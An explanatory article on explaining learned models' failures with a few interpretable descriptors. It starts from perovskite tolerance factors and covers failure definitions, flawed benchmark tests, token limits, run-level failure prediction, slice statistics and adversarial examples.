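# Explaining a model's failures with a few interpretable descriptors

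## What a descriptor is and how it could explain a model's failures

A descriptor is a quantity or property that is simple enough for a person to read and can be used to predict something more complicated. Materials scientists use descriptors to judge whether a compound will take a particular crystal structure before anyone makes it. Descriptors may also help explain the failures of learned models, which are programs, such as neural networks, that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A learned model can be right on most inputs, but the people who run it often cannot tell beforehand which ones it will get wrong. An explanation by descriptors would name a few readable properties of the input, the task or the model's internal state, and give a short rule for predicting failure from them.

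Materials science has the longer record with descriptors, and one of its examples is small enough to work by hand.

### Two tolerance factors

A perovskite is a crystal with the formula ABX3, where A and B are positive ions and X is a negative one such as oxygen or iodine. Six X ions surround each B ion in an octahedron, the octahedra join at their corners, and the larger A ion sits in the cavity between them. In 1926 Victor Goldschmidt gave a condition for ions of given sizes to fit together in this way. Treat the ions as hard spheres and draw a cube of edge a, with A at the corners, B at the centre and X in the middle of each face. The distance from B to X is a/2, and the distance from A to X is half a face diagonal, a/√2. Both pairs of ions can touch only if rA + rX = √2 (rB + rX), where each r is an ionic radius. The tolerance factor is the ratio of the two sides:

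t = (rA + rX) / (√2 (rB + rX))

For strontium titanate, SrTiO3, Shannon's *Revised Effective Ionic Radii and Systematic Studies of Interatomic Distances* (1976) lists radii of 0.605 ångström for titanium and 1.40 for oxygen, and MIT's *Radius Ratios and Symmetry in Ionic Crystals* (2005) gives 1.44 for strontium with twelve oxygen neighbours. So t = (1.44 + 1.40) / (1.414 × (0.605 + 1.40)) = 2.84 / 2.835, or about 1.00. The ions fit almost perfectly, and strontium titanate is a cubic perovskite. According to *Physics of SrTiO3-based heterostructures and nanostructures* (2017), perovskites with t above 1, such as barium titanate at 1.063, are often ferroelectric (their ions shift off centre and leave a built-in electric polarisation), while in those with t below 1, such as calcium titanate at 0.946, the octahedra tend to rotate instead.

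Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2018) tested t on 576 compounds whose structures were already known from experiments, in *New Tolerance Factor to Predict the Stability of Perovskite Oxides and Halides* (published in *Science Advances* in 2019). They used an algorithm to choose the best window for t, 0.825 to 1.059, and classified every compound inside it as a perovskite. This classified 74% of the compounds correctly. Always answering "perovskite" would have been correct for 54%, since 313 of the 576 are perovskites.

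They then proposed a replacement:

τ = rX/rB − nA (nA − (rA/rB) / ln(rA/rB))

Here nA is the oxidation state of A (its charge, 2 for strontium), and a compound counts as a perovskite if τ is below 4.18. For strontium titanate τ is about 3.80. On the same 576 compounds τ is correct for 92%, and the gain is very uneven across the negative ions:

| Compounds | Correct by t | Correct by τ |
|---|---|---|
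| Oxides | 83% | 92% |
| Fluorides | 83% | 92% |
| Chlorides | 51% | 90% |
| Bromides | 56% | 93% |
| Iodides | 33% | 91% |
| All 576 | 74% | 92% |

Both factors correctly classify 94% of the true perovskites, but t misclassifies 51% of the nonperovskites as perovskites, while τ misclassifies only 11%. For example, sodium beryllium chloride and lanthanum aluminate both have t of about 1.0, yet only the aluminate is a perovskite. Beryllium is too small to hold six chloride ions apart, and t has no separate term for this. τ includes the term rX/rB, which grows when B is too small for X. With Shannon's radii, τ is about 5.8 for the chloride and 1.8 for the aluminate.

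The 92% includes compounds used in the search for the formula. On the 116 compounds that Bartel and colleagues kept out of the search, τ scored 94%. They also report 91% on 918 double perovskite formulas (in which two different ions share the B site), but the always-yes rule would have scored 95% on these, because 868 of the 918 are perovskites.

The formulas also have different origins. Goldschmidt derived t from geometry, which shows when a perovskite is possible but not whether one will form. A computer search called SISSO picked τ out of about three billion candidate formulas because it sorted the compounds well. Bartel and colleagues could make physical sense of most of it afterwards, though they concede that the role of nA is "more difficult to parse". Although t has long been in use, the review *Band-like Carriers in a Soft, Anharmonic Lattice* (2026) still treats it as a heuristic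 and a way to describe trends, not as a law. The review also notes that even the radius is a modelling decision for molecular ions, because they are not spheres.

### Four conditions for a good descriptor

Ghiringhelli, Vybiral and colleagues (2014), in *Big Data of Materials Science*, complained that most studies chose their descriptors ad hoc, and set out four conditions that they considered important, if not necessary:

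1. The descriptor uniquely characterises the material and the elementary processes that bear on the property.
2. Similar materials get similar descriptor values, and very different materials get very different ones.
3. Obtaining the descriptor takes less computation than obtaining the property itself.
4. The descriptor has as few dimensions as possible for the accuracy one wants.

The condition on similarity matters more than it seems to. Ghiringhelli and colleagues tried to predict the energy difference between two crystal structures, rocksalt and zincblende, for 82 compounds of two elements each. The atomic numbers of the two elements are enough to identify the stable structure with quantum mechanics. A flexible regression on those two numbers fitted all 82 compounds with a typical error of 0.0002 electronvolts, but when the researchers hid a tenth of the compounds and predicted their values,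 the error rose to 0.19. Their own descriptor, two short formulas made from properties of the free atoms, had an error of 0.10 on the full set and 0.11 on hidden compounds.

Atomic numbers fail as descriptors because elements with adjacent numbers, such as fluorine (9), neon (10) and sodium (11), can differ greatly in their chemistry. A regression can memorise the value for each element but has little basis for interpolating between them. A neural network's raw input has much the same problem. The full text of a question, together with the network's settings, may completely determine the answer, but it is not a descriptor because nobody can tell from it which other questions will turn out the same way.

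Of these conditions, t does well on ease of computation and on dimension, since it is a single number that anyone can compute from a table of radii. It does badly on similarity, as the chloride and the aluminate with the same t show. Adding dimensions would often fix such faults but make the descriptor harder for people to read, and every later method for learned models faces the same tradeoff.

Some materials scientists require a descriptor to do more than predict. *SISSO* (Ouyang, Curtarolo and colleagues, 2017) defines descriptors as "the sets of parameters capturing the underlying mechanisms of a materials property". History suggests that a descriptor can be useful long before it meets that definition. *Learning physical descriptors for materials science by compressed sensing* (Ghiringhelli, Vybiral and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the periodic table, which chemists used to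 anticipate the properties of undiscovered elements about fifty years before quantum mechanics explained why it worked. For a model's failures, it is safer to start by requiring only that a descriptor predict them, and then to test whether it also captures a mechanism.

### The true answer, the output and the error

A descriptor has one thing to predict for a crystal, but three for a learned model. Let x be an input, y the true answer and f(x) the model's output. A descriptor of x may predict y, f(x) or the error, which in the simplest case is 1 when f(x) differs from y and 0 when they agree. People easily confuse these three, but a descriptor that predicts one well can predict another poorly.

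Goldschmidt's rule can serve as an example of the model. The input is a compound, the output is "yes" whenever t lies in the window, and the true answer is whether the compound is a perovskite.

- For the output, t is a perfect descriptor. Nothing else about the compound matters.
- For the true answer, t is mediocre, and τ is much better.
- For the error, the useful thing to know is the negative ion. The rule errs on 17% of oxides and 67% of iodides.

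Once t is known, the identity of the negative ion does not help predict the rule's output, but it does help predict whether that output is wrong. The rule is wrong for more than half of the iodides in this set, which the overall accuracy of 74% does not show. Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, criticize average test error in general for the same reason. They look instead for domains of applicability, which are regions defined by simple conditions where a model's error is low enough to rely on its predictions.

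### Why a model's errors are a moving target

Physics determines whether cesium lead iodide forms a perovskite under given conditions. A model's errors depend on the world, but also on its training data, its architecture (the form of the computation) and how its answers are graded. All of these can change while the inputs stay the same.

The tolerance factors already show this on a small scale. A warning to distrust predictions for iodides helps a great deal with t but not with τ, which does about as well on iodides as on everything else. A good explanation of the predictor's failures went out of date because the predictor improved, even though the iodides stayed the same.

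An apparent failure can also come from an error in the reference answers used to grade the model. Bartel and colleagues compared τ with quantum-mechanical calculations for 73 compounds and found nine disagreements. Two of these were calcium zirconate and calcium hafnate, which τ classed as stable and the calculations as unstable. Experiments show that both are perovskites with a distorted structure, but the calculations had assumed the ideal cubic one. Anyone who treated the calculations as correct would have recorded two failures of τ and might have looked for a descriptor to explain them.

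A descriptor can also stop working because the source of the inputs has changed. Draxl and Scheffler (2019), in *Big-Data-Driven Materials Science and its FAIR Data Infrastructure*, recall Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches. It worked well for some years but became partly unreliable in 2012, possibly because news reports prompted anxious searches and Google had changed how it recommended searches to users. Unlike τ, an explanation of a learned model's failures therefore needs to specify the model version, inputs and grading method it applies to.

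### Working vocabulary

Goldschmidt's rule is transparent, but most models that people want explained are not. A *black-box predictor* is a learned model whose outputs people can observe but whose computation they cannot follow. *Uncovering structure-property relationships of materials by subgroup discovery* (2016) distinguishes models by whether the descriptor's role in the prediction is explicit, and puts neural networks among the less interpretable ones. A *failure model* is a second, much smaller model that uses descriptors to predict whether, or how badly, the black-box predictor will err. A descriptor is only a *candidate descriptor* until someone knows whether it helps with that prediction.

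A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a property, and an error slice is one on which the model does worse than it does on average, as t does on iodides. *Coverage* is the share of inputs to which a slice or rule applies. A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of a complicated one. *Feature attribution* divides a model's output or error among the features of its input. *Held-out data* are examples that the investigator keeps out of the search for descriptors and uses only to test the result, such as the 116 compounds that Bartel and colleagues set aside.

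Researchers often score a failure model by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success. Suppose the model gives two failures risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

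An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to a reader and *faithful* if it is true of what the model actually does. Iodides show how an explanation can have one property without the other. *On the application of the tolerance factor* (Travis, Glover and colleagues, 2016) reports that t fails on the 32 known inorganic iodide perovskites and attributes this to the radii. Shannon derived most of his radii from oxides and fluorides, but bonds to the heavier halides are more covalent, so the listed sizes no longer hold. This is sensible chemistry, and a reader could well accept it without looking further.

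But Bartel and colleagues kept Shannon's radii and changed only the formula, and accuracy on the iodides rose from 33% to 91%. When they put revised radii of the kind that Travis and colleagues propose into τ, accuracy on the 129 affected compounds fell from 91% to 86%. They conclude that the fault in t is its form, not its inputs. The radii may still be partly at fault, since the search that produced τ used Shannon's values and the formula may compensate for their errors. Still, the covalency explanation looked complete until someone changed one part of the rule and checked how the errors changed. For neural networks, researchers disagree even about what such a test should consist of.

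Explaining a learned model's failures takes roughly four steps. The investigator first defines failure and sets held-out data aside, then draws up candidate descriptors. This second step is harder for a network than for a crystal because a network has no table of radii to start from. The third step is to fit an explanation, by searching for a short formula or rule, rating tasks on scales that people have written, clustering the failures and naming the clusters, building surrogates and attributions, or reading features from inside the network. Finally, the investigator must test whether the explanation is faithful, using data and interventions that played no part in the search.

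## Defining the failure and dividing the data

Different definitions of failure can lead to different descriptors, so an investigator should settle on a definition before the search begins. An investigator who has already seen the results may unintentionally choose the definition that makes a favourite descriptor look good.

### What counts as a failure

A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but a predicted quantity or a summary can be wrong by degrees. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) score the output a person wanted and the output the model gave, and count a failure when the two scores differ by more than a tolerance ε. If ε is 0.10, errors of 0.11 and 5 each count as one failure, and an error of 0.09 counts as none. This pass-or-fail measure suits someone who only needs to know whether an output is good enough. A graded loss keeps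 the sizes of the errors, but a few very large ones can dominate the average.

Errors can also be absolute or relative. Predicting 11 when the true value is 10 gives an absolute error of 1 and a relative error of 10%. Predicting 0.9 when the true value is 0.5 gives an absolute error of 0.4 and a relative error of 80%. If failure is defined by absolute error, the size of the true value may be the best descriptor of failure simply because large quantities leave more room for large errors. The choice matters in the oxide study by Sutton and colleagues, discussed again with the search for rules.

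Another choice is whether to study one model alone or to look for cases where it errs and another model succeeds. Much of what makes a task hard is common to many models. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that had each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times, and found a correlation of 0.86 between their per-task success rates. Descriptors of one model's failures on these tasks would therefore mostly describe hard tasks. Comparing two models removes much of this shared difficulty and excludes any task that neither can pass, so it is better for finding a weakness specific to one model.

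The investigator also needs a base rate to compare each group's failure rate with. In one set of agent tasks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, the failure rate was 58% overall, but 31% on tasks that the benchmark's makers had labelled easy, 71% on medium tasks and 96% on hard ones. A group of easy tasks with a 50% failure rate would look better than average even though it was much worse than other easy tasks. The overall rate is the right comparison for learning where to expect errors, but the rate on tasks of similar difficulty is better for finding an unusual weakness.

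### Four sources of apparent failure

When a grader marks an output wrong, any of these may have happened:

- The model gave a bad answer to a fair question.
- The input did not determine the answer, so no model could have predicted it.
- The reference answer or the test was wrong.
- Something cut the output off, or the grader could not read it.

Of the four kinds of failure, only a bad answer to a fair question is clearly the model's fault. But all four lower the score equally, and a descriptor may predict any of them.

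In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for bad questions and answers in fifteen older benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to test models. One question asked whether a baby in a photograph had socks on, although nobody could tell from the picture. Another, about bags of cookies, had a reference answer of 2, although the question itself said there were 14 bags. The researchers corrected the wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. On most of the benchmarks, such faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

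Some of the real failures that remained were quite regular. When asked which of two events came second, several January 2025 models named the first event more than 85% of the time. A good descriptor should identify a pattern like this, but the pattern is hard to see when bad questions account for half of the failures.

#### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Faulty tests are an even larger problem in some programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source software. A model reads the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds only if the fix passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.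 They found that at least 59.4% of them had flaws in the tests or description that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

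These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that its model found difficult. They amount to 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of all 500. But anyone explaining o3's failures would be working mostly with these 138 problems. A descriptor such as "the report does not name the function that the tests call" might predict the failures well, but it would describe the tests rather than o3.

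Successes can also be false, and an audit that examines only failures will not find them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled the parameter from the software's later history in its written reasoning. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken, some of them because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass.

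#### Outputs that end too early

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the people who run them usually limit the number of tokens in an output. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave the same limits to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on mathematics problems (MATH) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and collected 2,550 outputs. They recorded how each output ended before anyone judged whether it was correct:

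| Models and task | Token limit | Outputs | Cut off with no answer | Ended normally, no readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 2,048 | 450 | 49 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 2,048 | 300 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 8,192 | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen, ARC | 2,048 | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, ARC | 2,048 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The same limit therefore had unequal effects. Of the five DeepSeek outputs that were cut off, three became correct under the larger limit and two became wrong answers, so a cut-off can also hide an ordinary mistake.

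The grading method also affected which model scored higher. Under fixed rules for matching answers, DeepSeek scored 7.9 points below Qwen on MATH at the smaller limit. Yang and Hou then used three language models to recheck suspected grading errors and accepted only unanimous verdicts, which put DeepSeek 6.9 points above Qwen. But 93% of DeepSeek's rejected outputs were rechecked, compared with only 31% of Qwen's, which may explain part of the reversal.

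A larger token limit can also help separate failures that would otherwise look the same. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), Bulut had two small models attempt mathematics problems from scratch with limits from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. As the limit increased, Ministral-3's solve rate on problems that were not trivial for it rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's stayed between 10% and 12%. Most of Ministral-3's failures at the smallest limit were due to having too few tokens, but most of Gemma-4's were not, at least within this range.

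An agent, a program in which a language model uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can fail because the computer ends its run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that these infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under strict memory and processor limits and 0.5% with no limits, while the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Tripling the strict limits cut the errors to 2.1% but did not clearly change the success rate, since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could use methods that need more memory and processing power. Raising the limits therefore removes spurious failures at first, and then starts to make the tasks easier.

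Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0. They report that the remaining errors are largely refusals, where the model declines to do the task, and outputs that exceed the token limit. Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on what the investigator wants to explain, but refusals probably need different descriptors from wrong answers.

### Hard tasks and runs that go wrong

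Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A descriptor of the task has the same value on every attempt, so it can predict how often the agent will fail but not which attempts will fail.

A failure predictor can look much better than it is when its score pools runs from tasks of different difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two tasks from Django, a web programming framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, and uses no information from the run itself. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the harder task and the success from the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.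 In one pair, the reverse is true and the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 18 pairs each contain two runs of the same task, so they tie and count as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it is 0.5 within each task.

In general,

AUROC over all runs = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC between tasks

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the example w is 18%. In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was below 0.07%, so the overall figure says almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a good run from a bad one.

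Their largest collection has 80,036 runs of a programming agent with three Llama models. They compared a predictor that knew only how often the same model failed on the same task with predictors that saw the first few turns (steps) of the run:

| What the predictor uses | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
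| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

So the run contains some information, and more of it later on. But on 67,074 runs of a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, the figure within a task stayed at about 0.50 even after twenty turns. Across 17 models in another collection, failures tended to be less predictable in the more capable models (a correlation of −0.66), though the models also differ in other ways.

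Reading the model's internal state did not solve the problem. Bulut closely reconstructed a published predictor that reads this state after only four tokens of a mathematics solution. The reconstruction scored 0.849 over all problems but 0.496 within a problem. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues likewise found averages of about 0.51 within a task for programming agents. Their results make 0.55 or more unlikely for one of the two models, but their test could have missed a weak signal of around 0.53.

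They also replayed recorded runs under two fixed token budgets to find how good a predictor must be for stopping bad runs early to be worthwhile. It needed a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds come from one collection and would change with the budget. Knowing task difficulty was already useful, however. With another model's runs and a budget of two million tokens, favouring tasks with a good chance of success for the tokens they required solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when tasks were taken in turn.

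An investigator should decide whether to explain a task's failure rate or the failure of a single run. Properties of the input may be enough to explain the failure rate, but estimating that rate takes repeated attempts at the task. Explaining why one run of a task failed and another succeeded requires at least some descriptors of the runs.

### Training, search and held-out data

Three sets of examples have to stay separate. The black-box predictor learned from the *training set*, and its errors there are a poor guide to its errors elsewhere, as with the flexible regression of Ghiringhelli and colleagues. The investigator uses the *search set* to look for descriptors, adjust thresholds and fit the failure model. The investigator should ideally use the *held-out set* only once.

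Outsiders often do not know what was in a large language model's training set. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified problems. A descriptor that seems to predict skill on that benchmark may instead separate the problems a model has memorized from the rest.

The investigator should put all runs of a task in the same set, and do the same with all questions about the same passage. Otherwise the failure model can learn to recognise a task during the search and appear to predict its failures in the test. The investigator should also correct the labels of both successes and failures by the same rules in both sets.

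Bulut's study shows both the benefit and the drawback of this discipline. Before seeing any outcomes, he divided 89 problems into 54 for training the failure predictor, 18 for validation (checking choices along the way) and 17 for the final test. He also fixed the analysis in advance and ran the final test once. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens to a description of the problem raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. But the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so 17 test problems were too few to rule out either a harmful effect or a fairly useful one.

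### How many cases a group needs

Small numbers are a particular problem for error slices, because each slice contains only part of the data. Suppose that the model fails on 10% of all inputs and that a candidate slice has 8 failures in 40 cases, or 20%. The usual approximate 95% interval for a rate p from n independent cases is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.2 and n = 40, the standard error is 0.063 and the margin is 12 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 8% to 32%. The observed rate is double the base rate of 10%, but the interval still includes 10%.

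This formula is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that even with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which does not shrink too far when the rate is near 0 or 1. For 8 failures in 40, the Wilson interval is 10.5% to 34.8%, which just excludes 10%. When two reasonable formulas disagree like this, the slice is borderline and it makes sense to collect more data.

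For a margin of 10 points around a rate of 20%, the usual formula gives n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1², or about 60 cases inside the slice. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, about 250. If the slice covers 5% of inputs, finding 60 cases means testing about 1,200 inputs.

A slice with no failures needs the same caution, particularly if someone wants to call it a domain of applicability. For 0 failures in 40, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail there. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 9%.

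The cases must also be independent. Ten attempts at each of four tasks make 40 runs, but if the outcome depends mostly on the task, those runs carry little more information than four cases. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few cases, even the standard correction for clustered data gives confidence intervals that are too narrow.

Finally, the 8 failures in 40 should come from the held-out set. If the investigator picked the slice because its failure rate was high in the search set, chance has probably inflated that rate, and the inflation is likely to be larger if the search covered more candidates.

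## What makes a descriptor meaningful for a neural network

After defining failure and setting data aside, an investigator decides what to measure and which measurements qualify as descriptors.

### Six requirements

Three of the four conditions that Ghiringhelli and colleagues set for materials descriptors still matter for neural networks. A descriptor should be easy to compute and have few dimensions, and it can generalise only if inputs with similar values fail at similar rates. The fourth condition, unique identification, is less useful because a network's raw input already meets it without being a descriptor. With networks, unlike crystals, people may also disagree about a label, and a failure may come from the difficulty of the task rather than from the model.

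Suppose that a classifier names the animal in a photo. It errs on 10% of photos overall, but on 40% of those taken in snow, which make up 5% of the total. Someone therefore claims that it fails "in snow". This invented claim could fall short of any of six requirements:

1. Someone can measure the descriptor without running the model. A person can look for snow before the classifier sees the photo. "Photos on which the classifier is unsure" misses this requirement because it comes from the model's own output. It may still predict errors, but it leaves open why the classifier is unsure.
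2. Independent raters agree on it. One rater may count a white mountain on the horizon as "in snow" and another may not. Raw agreement is a poor measure for rare properties: two raters who each label a random 5% of photos as snowy agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible. Raters who agree on 95% of photos get (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
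3. It is much simpler than the model. "In snow" passes, but "in snow, unless the animal is dark or close to the camera, and never for foxes" is hard to remember and apply. A complicated instrument can still measure a simple property, so a neural network that tags photos as snowy is acceptable if people can check its tags by looking.
4. It predicts failure on new data. With 100 tags and up to four tags in a rule, there are about 4.1 million combinations, and some will match the failures by chance. Snow may look important in the search set and make no difference on held-out photos.
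5. It is informative about this model, beyond general difficulty. Snow can hide an animal's outline from any classifier, and from people. If other classifiers also err on 40% of the snowy photos, "in snow" describes hard photos, not a weakness of this classifier.
6. Changing it changes the failure rate. Photographers may stand further from animals in winter, which makes the animals smaller in snowy photos. If adding snow to a summer photo has no effect on the errors but shrinking the animal does, size is the better descriptor.

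How much each requirement matters depends on the purpose. Someone deciding which photos to send to a human reviewer can ignore the last two, since a hard photo needs review whatever makes it hard. An engineer who wants to repair the classifier needs both. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) was written for engineers, but its method finds correlations between visual features and failures, so people still have to judge which features cause the failures.

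A descriptor may also need to be paired with a class. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) studied a bird classifier whose training photos showed land birds mostly on land. It classified 87% of land birds correctly, but only 63% of those in photos tagged "black" and "sea". Water in the background helped it classify water birds. Snow could likewise help a classifier with polar bears and hurt it with foxes, and an average over all animals might hide both effects.

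### Where candidates come from

Investigators have several sources of candidate descriptors, and none of them is good on every count:

| Source | Example for snow | Cost | What it can describe | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded metadata | Month and place of the photo | Very low if the records exist | Only what someone chose to record | Gaps; stands in for the real cause |
| Measured properties | Share of nearly white pixels | Low | Anything with a formula | White sand counts as snow |
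| Ratings on written scales | "How much snow, from 0 to 5?" | High with human raters | Anything a person can define | Raters read the scale differently |
| Automatic tags | "Snow", from a tagging model | Low | Only what the tagger can recognise | Missed or false tags; unclear which object a tag refers to |
| Directions in an embedding | A direction along which snowy photos lie | Low once an embedding exists | Properties that nobody listed beforehand | Mixes several properties; the name may not fit |
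| Internal features | A unit that responds to snow | High; needs access to a network | Whatever that network has learned to detect | Hard to interpret |

Singla and colleagues avoided human labels because collecting them is slow and expensive, and because people may label visual attributes other than the ones a model uses. Automatic tags remove most of the expense. Rezaei and colleagues used a tagger called the Recognize Anything Model and checked it on 100 butterfly photos with 55 possible tags. On average, 87% of the tags it gave were correct, and it found 82% of those it should have given. These rates are good for single tags, but the tagger is less reliable for combinations. If misses are independent, it finds all the tags in a three-tag combination in only 55% (0.82³) of the photos that should have them. A tag's meaning can also be unclear. In a photo of a fox, "white" may refer to the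 fox or to something behind it.

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It gives similar lists to inputs it treats as alike, so an investigator can look for a region or direction where failures gather and then try to name it. This relies on inputs with shared properties being close together, which is only loosely true of embeddings. Rezaei and colleagues measured distances between photos of faces, each with 40 possible labels, in the embedding of a widely used model called CLIP. Pairs that shared at least five labels were farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation. For bird photos that shared at least 24 of 312 labels, the figure was 12%, so distance has some relation to shared labels. But a group of neighbours can easily have no readable property in common. DOMINO, a method that clusters images in this kind of space,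 described one group of fox photos as "a photo of the titanic sinking".

A less obvious fault of internal features is that they may play no part in the classifier that fails. Singla and colleagues acknowledge this of their features, which are attributes of the photos and come from a second network. They chose a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise. They worked out what each feature responds to by looking at the photos that activate it most, studying heatmaps, and altering photos to strengthen it.

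### Features that people cannot see

Whatever the source of a descriptor, a person eventually has to understand it, and researchers disagree about whether people always can. Results from Rezaei and colleagues, who described failures in ordinary words, support the optimistic view. On a dataset of 88,400 photos in 17 classes, they found 132 groups, each defined by up to four tags, on which accuracy was at least 30 points below the class average. In 86% of these groups, accuracy on unseen photos was at least 25 points below average. But they focused on whether the descriptions generalise rather than on what share of all failures they cover, so their results do not show that most failures are describable.

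The best-known evidence on the pessimistic side comes from adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a model err, usually with changes too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes exploit patterns that help with classification. Many researchers had treated the errors as accidents of training or geometry.

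"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right class. A useful feature is *non-robust* if small, deliberate changes to the inputs can push this average below zero.

To test whether such features are enough to learn from, they took each training photo, chose a new class for it, and altered it slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in that class. They then labelled it with the new class. A person would see a dog with the label "cat". They trained new classifiers on these photos and tested them on ordinary photos with correct labels:

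| Training photos | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always swapped for the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The last row is the most striking because everything a person can see there consistently points to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, their explanations can't be expected to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

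For the claim about snow, this means that two snowy fox photos could look the same to every rater and still get different answers from the network. The pattern that separates them might predict failures on new photos, and altering it might change whether the network fails, but raters can't agree about a pattern they can't see. However, Ilyas and colleagues tested what networks can learn and did not measure how many errors on unaltered photos come from such patterns.

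*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes what these patterns are. Li and colleagues trained networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on the original images. On the dataset Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained on non-robust features kept about 65% of the original accuracy when they learned with labels, but less than 15% under two methods that learn without labels. Networks trained on robust features kept more than 75% under all three methods. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that depend on the training method. That may be right, but it doesn't help explain a classifier trained with labels, because any shortcut the classifier uses is still part of how it works.

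*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many adversarial perturbations are entangled with robust features, and so may be easier to interpret than their noise-like appearance suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these features in their own categories if they could recognise them.

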